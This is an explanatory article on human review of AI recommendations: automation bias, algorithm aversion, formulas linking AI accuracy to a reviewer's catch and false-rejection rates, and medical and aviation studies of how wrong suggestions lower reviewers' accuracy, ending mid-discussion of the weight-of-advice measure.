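# When AI recommendations are wrong and the human reviewer is fallible: combined error and what acceptance rates reveal

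## How recommendation and human review work together, and how both can fail

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes a decision and a person accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. Radiologists read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas, pilots act on warnings from flight computers, and security analysts work from AI summaries of intelligence reports. The AI system is called the recommender, and the person is called the reviewer, the operator or the human in the loop. Organisations usually adopt this arrangement hoping that the reviewer will catch the recommender's mistakes. But reviewers also make mistakes, and the quality of the final decisions depends on how often the two kinds of mistake coincide.

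### One receipt, four outcomes

An accounts office, for example, files every staff receipt under a spending category. A receipt from a café inside a railway station belongs under "meals", but the recommender suggests "travel" because the merchant's name contains the word "station". A clerk reviews the receipt and the suggestion side by side. She can press a button to accept the suggestion, or open a list and choose another category. If she chooses "meals", the review has worked, but if she accepts "travel", the wrong suggestion becomes the office's decision. The category she chooses goes into the ledger, and from there into the budget and the tax return. Nobody looks at the receipt again unless an auditor happens to select it.

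Over a month the office handles 1,000 receipts. With invented but plausible numbers, they might divide as follows.

| | Clerk accepts | Clerk rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | 882 (correct entry) | 18 (good suggestion lost) | 900 |
| Suggestion is wrong | 60 (error goes through) | 40 (error caught) | 100 |
| Total | 942 | 58 | 1,000 |

Suggestion accuracy (a) is the share of suggestions that are correct before review, here 90%. The clerk's catch rate (r) is the share of wrong suggestions she rejects, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Her false rejection rate (f) is the share of correct suggestions she rejects, here 18 of 900, or 2%.

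Catching an error does not always mean fixing it. Having ruled out "travel", the clerk might settle on "entertainment", which is also wrong. The repair rate (c) is the share of caught errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. Suppose she repairs 30 of the 40, so that c is 75%. (Where there are only two possible answers, such as "approve" and "refuse", rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, and c is 1.)

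Final accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct after review, is then 882 plus 30 out of 1,000, or 91.2%. The recommender alone would have reached 90%, so the clerk's month of reviewing produced twelve more correct entries. The acceptance rate (A), the share of all suggestions, right or wrong, that she accepted, is 94.2%. It is the easiest of these figures to collect, because the office can count clicks without knowing any of the right answers. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which suggestions were wrong. One way to do this is to mix planted errors, suggestions that the office already knows to be wrong, with the real ones and count how many the clerk rejects.

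### Automation bias and its two errors

Some of the 60 errors the clerk missed may have been hard for anyone to spot. Others may reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it. The term comes from research on pilots. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described people using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they relied on the machine's signal instead of checking for themselves.

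The bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it, as when the clerk accepts "travel" for a receipt that lists a sandwich and a coffee. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not flag a problem. Suppose the office's software also warns of duplicate claims, but an employee submits the same hotel bill twice and the clerk pays both because no warning appears.

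Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, distinguish compliance, which is acting when a system gives a warning, from reliance, which is taking no action when the system indicates that all is well. Undue compliance leads to errors of commission, and undue reliance leads to errors of omission. The absence of a warning therefore also counts as a suggestion, which the reviewer accepts by doing nothing. A log that records only clicks does not capture this acceptance.

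In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count following a wrong suggestion as automation bias only when contradicting evidence is available. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree, but not if there is no contrary evidence. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. They distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence within their reach, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. They cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which fired on a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. The operators had acted on the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect.

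Words such as "complacency" and "over-reliance" imply that the reviewer is at fault, and Alberdi and colleagues argue that these terms often misdescribe what happened. They cite work suggesting that operators may know a tool is imperfect and still choose to depend on it because they need their attention for other tasks. In their own research on breast screening, software prompts made some readers' decisions worse on some cases, and this could happen even when readers said they mistrusted the tool. A writer who leaves typing errors to a spell-checker in order to concentrate on the argument is making a sensible choice, but will still miss some misspelled words. Such misses lower the catch rate just as careless ones do, so the reasons for a low catch rate have to be investigated separately.

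### Algorithm aversion

Reviewers can also trust recommendations too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's reluctance to use an algorithm that forecasts better than a human. They illustrate it with a driver who shrugs off her own bad choice of route but loses confidence in a GPS device that makes the same mistake.

In their five studies, participants forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done on their course, and chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Before choosing, some watched the model perform, some watched the human, some watched both and some watched neither. The model was more accurate throughout. Human forecasters produced 15–29% more error on the student task and 90–97% more on a second task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model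 perform, and therefore seen it err, were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 participants who watched both, 83% saw the model beat the human, and they too tended to choose the model less often. Watching a human err did not have a comparable effect on whether people chose the human.

Aversion of this kind would presumably produce a high false rejection rate in a review process. This is an inference, because these participants chose once between two forecasters, for a single forecast or a batch, and did not accept or reject a series of suggestions. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) compares the aversion finding with experiments from 2019 in which people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, and concludes that neither result supports a general claim about how executives treat AI. An organisation therefore cannot know in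 advance whether its reviewers will tend to accept too many suggestions or reject too many. They may even do both, accepting routine errors while overruling good suggestions in cases they feel strongly about.

### From control rooms to cockpits

The difficulty is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process industries such as chemical production, where computers were taking over from manual operators. Designers installed an automatic system because it could do the job better than the operator, she observed, and then asked the operator to check that it was working. She gave several reasons to expect trouble:

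- Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be an inexperienced one by the time the machine fails.
- A computer that weighs more factors, more quickly, than a person can leaves that person no way to check its reasoning as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what that verdict is worth.

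Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

Her points about skill and about judging a superior system apply to the accounts clerk, and they apply more strongly as the recommender improves. Her half-hour limit does not apply directly, because the clerk has to act on every receipt rather than watch a steady dial.

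Bainbridge relied largely on argument, and the experimental evidence came from aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes later simulated flights in which the alert system announced a false engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. They then stated in a questionnaire that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

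*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the full design of an experiment that isolates the effect of an automated aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Across eight sessions, 100 events required them to press a particular button. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on another six.

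Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, so they caught about 35% of them. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% on average when it had announced 94% of events.

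Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The aid alone was right on 88 events. Its users responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve events where it failed, but went wrong on about five of the events where its prompt was correct, so their checking added less than one correct response to the aid's own total.

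The omission result is stronger because both groups faced identical events. The commission figure has no such comparison, since the group without the aid had no directives to follow. The participants were students earning course credit in a simple simulation, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts for professionals. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no measurable difference from adding a second crew member, telling people that they must verify the aid's directives, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Compared with the usual training, teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omissions unchanged.

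### Why better AI does not remove the problem

Today's recommenders are far more capable than a cockpit alert system of the 1990s, and as their errors become rarer, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation makes fewer mistakes. If the office's recommender were right 99% of the time, a clerk who accepted everything would also be right 99% of the time. But the remaining 1% may include the cases that matter most.

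In the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review with contributions from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that AI systems have generally become more reliable and that companies deploy them much more widely as a result. They also find that the systems still commonly make mistakes on more complex tasks, that even leading models give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates, and that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical domains require. AI has advanced quickly since the review appeared in February 2026, so its error rates will become outdated sooner than its account of the human reviewer. Reviewers have little reason to check a wrong answer that is fluent and confident, and each correct answer before it makes checking seem less worthwhile.

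Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools. Among other evidence, they cite an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. They also report a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI support was about 6% lower after they had worked with it for several months, which closely matches Bainbridge's worry about fading skills.

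## Calculating the final error rate from the AI's errors and the reviewer's

A reviewed decision is wrong if the reviewer fails to correct a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one. Both can't happen in the same decision, so the final error rate is the share of decisions with the first error plus the share with the second.

### Building the formula

The AI's suggestion is wrong in a share 1 − a of all cases. The reviewer catches a share r of these errors and corrects a share c of those she catches, so a share 1 − r·c of the wrong suggestions still end in a wrong decision. These make up (1 − a)(1 − r·c) of all cases. They include the errors she misses and those she catches but replaces with another wrong answer.

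Right suggestions make up a share a of all cases, and the reviewer rejects a share f of them. If every such rejection ends in a wrong decision, this adds a·f. The assumption is exact when there are only two possible answers. It is too harsh when a rejection sends the case to a colleague who may restore the right answer. Together:

**final error = (1 − a)(1 − r·c) + a·f**

The accounts clerk's final error rate is 0.10 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.75) + 0.90 × 0.02, or 8.8%, which matches her final accuracy of 91.2%.

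Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used the same structure for radiologists reading mammograms with software prompts. They took the reader's chance of failing when the software fails and when it succeeds, and weighted each by how often that case arises. Both kinds of failure occur in practice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, human readers read mammograms after an AI system and missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, but it had correctly flagged the other 13, which the human readers dismissed.

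### How poor suggestions compound poor review

The table gives errors per 1,000 cases when the reviewer rejects 2% of correct suggestions and repairs every error she catches.

| Suggestion accuracy | Errors without review | Errors after review, catch rate 60% | Errors after review, catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 24 | 28 |
| 87% | 130 | 69 | 121 |
| 60% | 400 | 172 | 332 |

At 87% accuracy, the recommender makes 130 wrong suggestions in 1,000. A reviewer who catches 60% of them lets 52 through and rejects about 17 good suggestions, for a total of 69 errors. If her catch rate falls to 20%, she lets 104 through and the total rises to 121, only 9 fewer than without review. A fall of that size is plausible, since the students in Skitka's experiment caught only about 35% of wrong directives.

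With a recommender that is right only 60% of the time, the same fall in catch rate raises errors from 172 to 332, an increase of 160, compared with 52 at 87% accuracy. The increase is larger because the reviewer has three times as many wrong suggestions to miss. In general, a drop in the catch rate raises the final error rate by (1 − a)·c times the size of the drop. Inattentive reviewers therefore add the most errors in organisations with weak recommenders.

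The table holds the catch rate fixed while accuracy changes, which real reviewers may not do. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts only as long as checking saves time overall. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and cleaning up after one that slips through takes 600. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that level, the worker checks less as the drafts improve, and the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at about 0.85%, so a more accurate AI saves time without reducing final errors. The worker's catch rate is about 92% when one draft in ten is faulty but only 58% when one in fifty is.

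This result is theoretical and assumes the worker knows the true error rate. Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people, and those reviewers tended to check either everything or nothing. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a catch rate measured with one recommender will stay the same with a better one.

### When review makes decisions worse

Without review, the error rate is 1 − a. Review removes (1 − a)·r·c of those errors and adds a·f new ones. It therefore reduces the number of errors only when

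**(1 − a)·r·c > a·f**

The top row of the table fails this test. At 99% accuracy, 10 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and the reviewer catches 6 of them. But she also rejects 2% of the 990 correct ones, which is about 20. Together with the 4 errors she misses, these wrong rejections raise the error rate from 1% to about 2.4%.

Solving the condition for a shows that review stops helping once a reaches r·c / (r·c + f). With a 2% false rejection rate and full repair, this threshold is about 97% for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and about 91% for one who catches 20%. At 99% accuracy, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would have to reject fewer than about 0.6% of correct suggestions to be useful. Improving the recommender does not solve the problem, because even with a perfect one, the reviewer's false rejections would leave a final error rate of f.

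The same problem arises in factory inspection. Case, Bennett and Schmidt derived formulas for the quality of goods leaving inspection when inspectors both pass faulty items and reject sound ones. Yang and Chang (2014), in *A Study on Overestimating a Given Fraction Defective by an Imperfect Inspector*, cite an earlier proof by Yang that inspection followed by rework raises the share of faulty items whenever that share starts below a critical value. They also describe an inspector of display components who missed 4.5% of faulty items and rejected 0.86% of sound ones. A reviewer with those rates would be far better than any in the table, but by the formula she would still add more errors than she removed if fewer than about 0.9% of the AI's suggestions were wrong.

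Passing this test means only that review beats accepting every suggestion. A person working without the recommender might do better still.

### Why multiplying separate error rates is too optimistic

The formula needs a catch rate, r, measured on wrong suggestions that the reviewer has seen. Organisations often lack that figure, though they may know how often the recommender errs in tests and how often their staff err when working alone. Multiplying those two error rates assumes that reviewers miss wrong suggestions as often as they err alone. If the recommender is wrong 13% of the time and the reviewer 22% of the time, this calculation predicts that both will be wrong in about 2.9% of cases.

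This calculation is valid only if the AI and the reviewer make mistakes independently. Often the same cases are harder for both. Suppose there are two possible answers, so the AI and the reviewer agree whenever both are wrong, and 200 of 1,000 cases are hard.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Recommender wrong | 40 (5%) | 90 (45%) | 130 (13%) |
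| Reviewer's error rate working alone | 10% | 70% | 22% |
| Both wrong | 4 | 63 | 67 |

The recommender is still wrong 13% of the time overall and the reviewer 22%, but both are wrong in 67 cases rather than 29, because the recommender's mistakes fall mostly on hard cases, where the reviewer is weakest. She therefore catches about 48% of the wrong suggestions, although she is right 78% of the time overall.

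So far the reviewer has judged each case as she would alone. Now suppose seeing a wrong suggestion makes her less likely to reach the right answer, so that she catches 80% of errors on easy cases instead of 90%, and 10% on hard cases instead of 30%. The number of errors she misses rises to 89, and her catch rate falls to 32%. If she also rejects 2% of correct suggestions, the final error rate is 10.6%. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the reviewer's error rate when working alone, then adding the same false rejections, would give 4.6%.

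In the version where she judges as she would alone, the gap between 67 and 29 is the covariance of the two error rates, which measures how much they rise and fall together from case to case. Strigini and colleagues correct the product of the separate rates by adding this covariance. Reliability engineers face the same problem with backup components. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains that when a component's chance of failure varies with operating conditions, a system with backups is less reliable than it would be if its components failed independently. He also shows that components made deliberately different can, in theory, do better than independent ones. A recommender that was strong on exactly the cases people find hard would have this advantage.

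### Evidence that people and AI fail on the same cases

In current systems, the AI's errors and the reviewer's are mostly not independent. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including factual questions and whether an AI agent had acted unsafely. They took the most common answer from each group of three people. Without AI help, these groups were right on 62.5% of questions, but on only 36.7% of those that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. Their figures imply that the groups and the model were both wrong on about 22% of questions, where independent errors would have given 13%.

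Human and model errors overlapped only partly, with a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical mistakes. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini was 0.60, so people were a more independent check on a model than another model was. However, Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models often failed and recruited online workers rather than specialists, so the overlap may be quite different in a hospital or an accounts office.

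*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ten datasets that included skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI was wrong and one person, judging alone, had disagreed with it, a second person who also had not seen the AI's answer was right only 47% of the time. The second person therefore agreed with the AI's mistake slightly more often than not, even though the AI could not have influenced them.

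Their mathematical model nonetheless treats human and AI errors as independent. In 37 of 41 comparisons, it correctly predicted whether showing people the AI's advice or having a second person settle disagreements between a human and the AI would be more accurate. Assuming independence may therefore be acceptable for ranking procedures, but it is a poor way to estimate how many errors will get through.

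The overlap in errors varies a great deal by task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events but 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Part of the higher figure presumably reflects surprises that no forecaster could have foreseen. Instructing the model to reason against the consensus reduced the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. No other prompt they tried made either correlation negative.

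There are signs that AI and human readers differ in the kinds of cancer they miss on mammograms. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the AI and the human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the humans missed. Because the researchers selected cases of disagreement, this comparison leaves out the cancers that both missed, and we cannot use it to estimate how much their errors overlap.

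Evidence also supports the other part of the worked example, in which the suggestion itself lowers the catch rate. When Shi and colleagues gave people three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 61.7% with help and 62.5% without, because people with help did better where Sonnet was right. The records do not establish that people were randomly assigned to the two conditions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

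Seeing an AI's answers does not always make people less accurate when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

### Why a catch rate does not transfer between settings

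If the catch rate differs between easy and difficult cases, the overall rate will change with the mix of cases, even when the reviewer and the recommender stay the same. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures for patients who have cancer. Their software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. The reader finds 82% of the easy cancers the software misses and 10% of the difficult ones.

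These figures give a catch rate of about 39% in a trial where 20% of the cancers are difficult, and about 54% in a clinic where only 10% are. A trial with unusually easy cases would instead make the reviewers look better than they will be in use.

In the clinic example, the reader and software together miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% reduces this only to 18.7%, because the reader was finding most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers reduces it to 17.1%, although they are only a tenth of all cancers. A developer who wants better final decisions should therefore work on the cases where the reviewer depends most on the suggestion, even if this improves the recommender's overall accuracy less.

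### When one mistake costs more than another

The formula counts every error equally, but an organisation may care much more about some errors than others. Suppose that a recommender only ever suggests paying a refund, and a reviewer decides whether to pay. Accepting a wrong suggestion gives money to someone with no right to it, and rejecting a correct one denies money to someone who is owed it. Review is then worthwhile when

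**(1 − a)·r·c × cost of a wrong payment > a·f × cost of a wrong refusal**

At 99% accuracy, with a 60% catch rate and a 2% false rejection rate, review stops 6 wrong payments per 1,000 suggestions and creates about 20 wrong refusals. Review more than doubles the number of errors, but is still worth doing if a wrong payment costs more than 3.3 times as much as a wrong refusal. At 87% accuracy and a 20% catch rate, with the same false rejection rate, review stops 26 wrong payments and creates about 17 wrong refusals. This reduces the number of errors, but the organisation would do better to accept every suggestion if a wrong refusal costs more than 1.5 times as much as a wrong payment.

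When the AI can recommend either of two answers, the harm from an error has to be judged by the final outcome. In breast screening, accepting a wrong "clear" and rejecting a correct "suspicious" both leave a cancer undetected. The solution is to apply the formula separately to patients with and without cancer, then weight the results. Strigini and colleagues work through only missed cancers and note that the same equations describe false alarms. Separating the groups also avoids a misleading average. Fewer than 1% of the people screened have cancer, so an AI that called every mammogram clear would be more than 99% accurate while missing every cancer.

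The reviewer's time also costs money. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), reviewing a case is worth the cost if the chance that the AI is right is less than 1 − (error rate after review) − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). Suppose that an error costs £50, a review costs £1 and the recommender is 87% accurate. Accepting everything costs an average of £6.50 per case in errors. With a 60% catch rate, review reduces the total to £4.47, including the reviewer's time. With a 20% catch rate, the total is £7.07, which is more than the cost of accepting everything.

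## Measuring how far wrong suggestions lower reviewers' accuracy

The calculations above assumed catch rates such as 60% and 20%. Researchers, mostly in medicine, have measured how reviewers perform when a suggestion is wrong, and they report accuracy losses ranging from a few percentage points to 60 or more. Some of that spread reflects real differences between reviewers and tasks. The rest arises because researchers measure the loss against different baselines.

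### Three ways to measure the effect

One approach is to give reviewers the same cases with and without advice. The accounts office could have its clerk categorise 200 receipts alone, wait until she has forgotten them, and then have her categorise them again with suggestions. If her accuracy on the receipts with wrong suggestions fell from 70% to 40%, those suggestions lowered it by 30 percentage points. Harder receipts can't explain the drop, because she saw the same ones both times. But she may have improved with practice or remembered a few answers, and either would make the measured drop too small. The approach also needs many cases, because a good recommender makes few mistakes.

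Researchers can avoid that shortage by writing wrong suggestions themselves. They can also choose at random which cases receive one, so that the errors do not cluster on hard cases as real ones do. However, many of these experiments have no unaided condition and compare accuracy under wrong suggestions with accuracy under right ones. Suppose the clerk scores 60% alone, 80% with right suggestions and 40% with wrong ones. The gap is 40 points, but wrong suggestions lower her accuracy by only 20, and right suggestions raise it by the other 20.

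A third method is to have the reviewer answer first, then show her the suggestion and let her revise her answer. Researchers count how often a correct first answer becomes a wrong final one. The resulting rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, the clerk's first answer was right on 70 of those 100 receipts, and she changes 28 of the 70 to wrong answers. Those changes make up 2.8% of all receipts, 28% of wrong suggestions, or 40% of correct first answers followed by a wrong suggestion. The count also excludes errors made because a reviewer saw the suggestion first and never examined the case properly, which may be common in ordinary work. If the two answers are weeks apart, some would have changed without any advice.

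When there are only two possible answers, accuracy under wrong suggestions is simply the catch rate, r. With more than two it is r·c.

### Mammograms with right and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that guides follow-up care. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the AI was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

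When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the inexperienced, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made the finding look more serious than it was.

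The same radiologists misrated nearly a fifth of the mammograms that came with correct suggestions. If these rates held across all 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group would have rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced group about 71%. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have rated 70% correctly.

Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided condition, so the fall of up to 60 points they found in accuracy combines harm from wrong suggestions with help from right ones. A similar pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. Radiologists were right on 78% of decisions when the AI was right, 28% when it was wrong, and 61% when they didn't consult it. If their unaided accuracy would have been the same whether the AI was right or wrong, right suggestions added about 17 points and wrong ones took away about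 33. But the AI may have been wrong on harder cases, which would make the harm less than 33 points.

In a more recent experiment, ten readers judged the same 60 mammography cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool marking suspicious areas. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published the results in July 2026, and the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported them in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intensively when using the AI.

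The 14 false alarms had the opposite effect. Without the AI, readers correctly cleared only 21% of these healthy cases, so people also tended to misread the images that the software got wrong. With the AI, they cleared 39%. Low scores may have reassured readers, since the tool rated the suspicion of each marked area out of 100 and displayed areas scoring as low as 10. Practice could also have contributed, since the unaided round always came first.

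False alarms did mislead some readers of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on 30 readings. The rate at which readers catch an AI's missed findings therefore can't be used as the rate at which they catch its false alarms, and even the direction of the effect may differ between tools.

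### Physicians trained in AI literacy

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice as well as the usual reference sources. Half received the model's advice unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

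Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The group with unmodified advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the participant's top diagnosis was correct was 18.3 points lower in the group with flawed advice, also after adjustment.

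These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, it scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Not everyone saw the errors, because consulting the model was optional. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for doctors from NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it.

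The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial can't show whether training reduced the effect, because it had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without the model, so part of the difference may be due to help that the group given flawed suggestions did not receive.

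### Is the machine to blame, or any wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected to the trial's central term, automation bias. They argued that wrong information of any kind lowers diagnostic accuracy, so a lower score after wrong AI advice is not by itself evidence of that bias. A colleague's mistaken note might have misled a physician just as badly. Their objection to the trial's design is sound, because every participant received advice from the same source.

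To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give physicians identical wrong advice and vary only its stated source. One group would be told the advice came from ChatGPT, another that it came from a colleague, and a third would get no advice. If both advised groups were less accurate than the third by the same amount, the cause would be misleading advice in general. A larger drop in the ChatGPT group would point to something specific to machines.

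In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran most of this comparison with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as an AI's for some participants and as an experienced radiologist's for others.

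Both groups of doctors were far less accurate with wrong advice. The label made no measurable difference to their accuracy, although radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it. Susceptibility varied widely between individuals. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other physicians got both right.

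This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it may not apply to language models, which produce longer and more fluent arguments than the brief advice in an X-ray experiment. The label may matter in other conditions. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials but only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI.

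The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Teaching reviewers to distrust machines would do little about a weakness for advice in general.

### Heart sounds from a failing AI

An AI system can become less reliable while in use, for example after a technical fault or a change in the patients it serves, and organisations often count on reviewers to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether reviewers do notice in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026).

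The researchers recruited 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, and asked them to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its suggestions so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. As a further clue in the last block, the picture of the sound wave came from a different recording than the sound.

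Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and every suggestion in the last block was wrong, 58% is also their catch rate for that block. That is well above the catch rates of Dratsch's radiologists but close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When the researchers asked open questions afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 18 reported noticing a decline. Participants' average trust in it fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale while the system went from nearly always right to always wrong.

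Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the suggestion, and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this form of cognitive forcing, a common proposal for keeping reviewers mentally engaged, to help, but it did not. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% of their final answers correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. The change in accuracy across blocks differed significantly between the two groups, but their overall accuracy did not.

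The judge-first group's first answers also provide an unaided baseline. They were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so the later recordings were no harder and the mismatched pictures did not in themselves lower accuracy. Accuracy fell after participants saw the suggestions and gave up correct answers of their own. The mismatch may still have affected how much they relied on the AI, and because the blocks always came in the same order, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of falling reliability from that of fatigue.

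Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: doing better than the AI alone, or doing no worse than people alone. In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people alone.

### Smaller and mixed effects

Some experiments have found much less harm. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. AI support improved accuracy overall. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

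With a numerical suggestion, a reviewer can also move part of the way towards it. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure of this, the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

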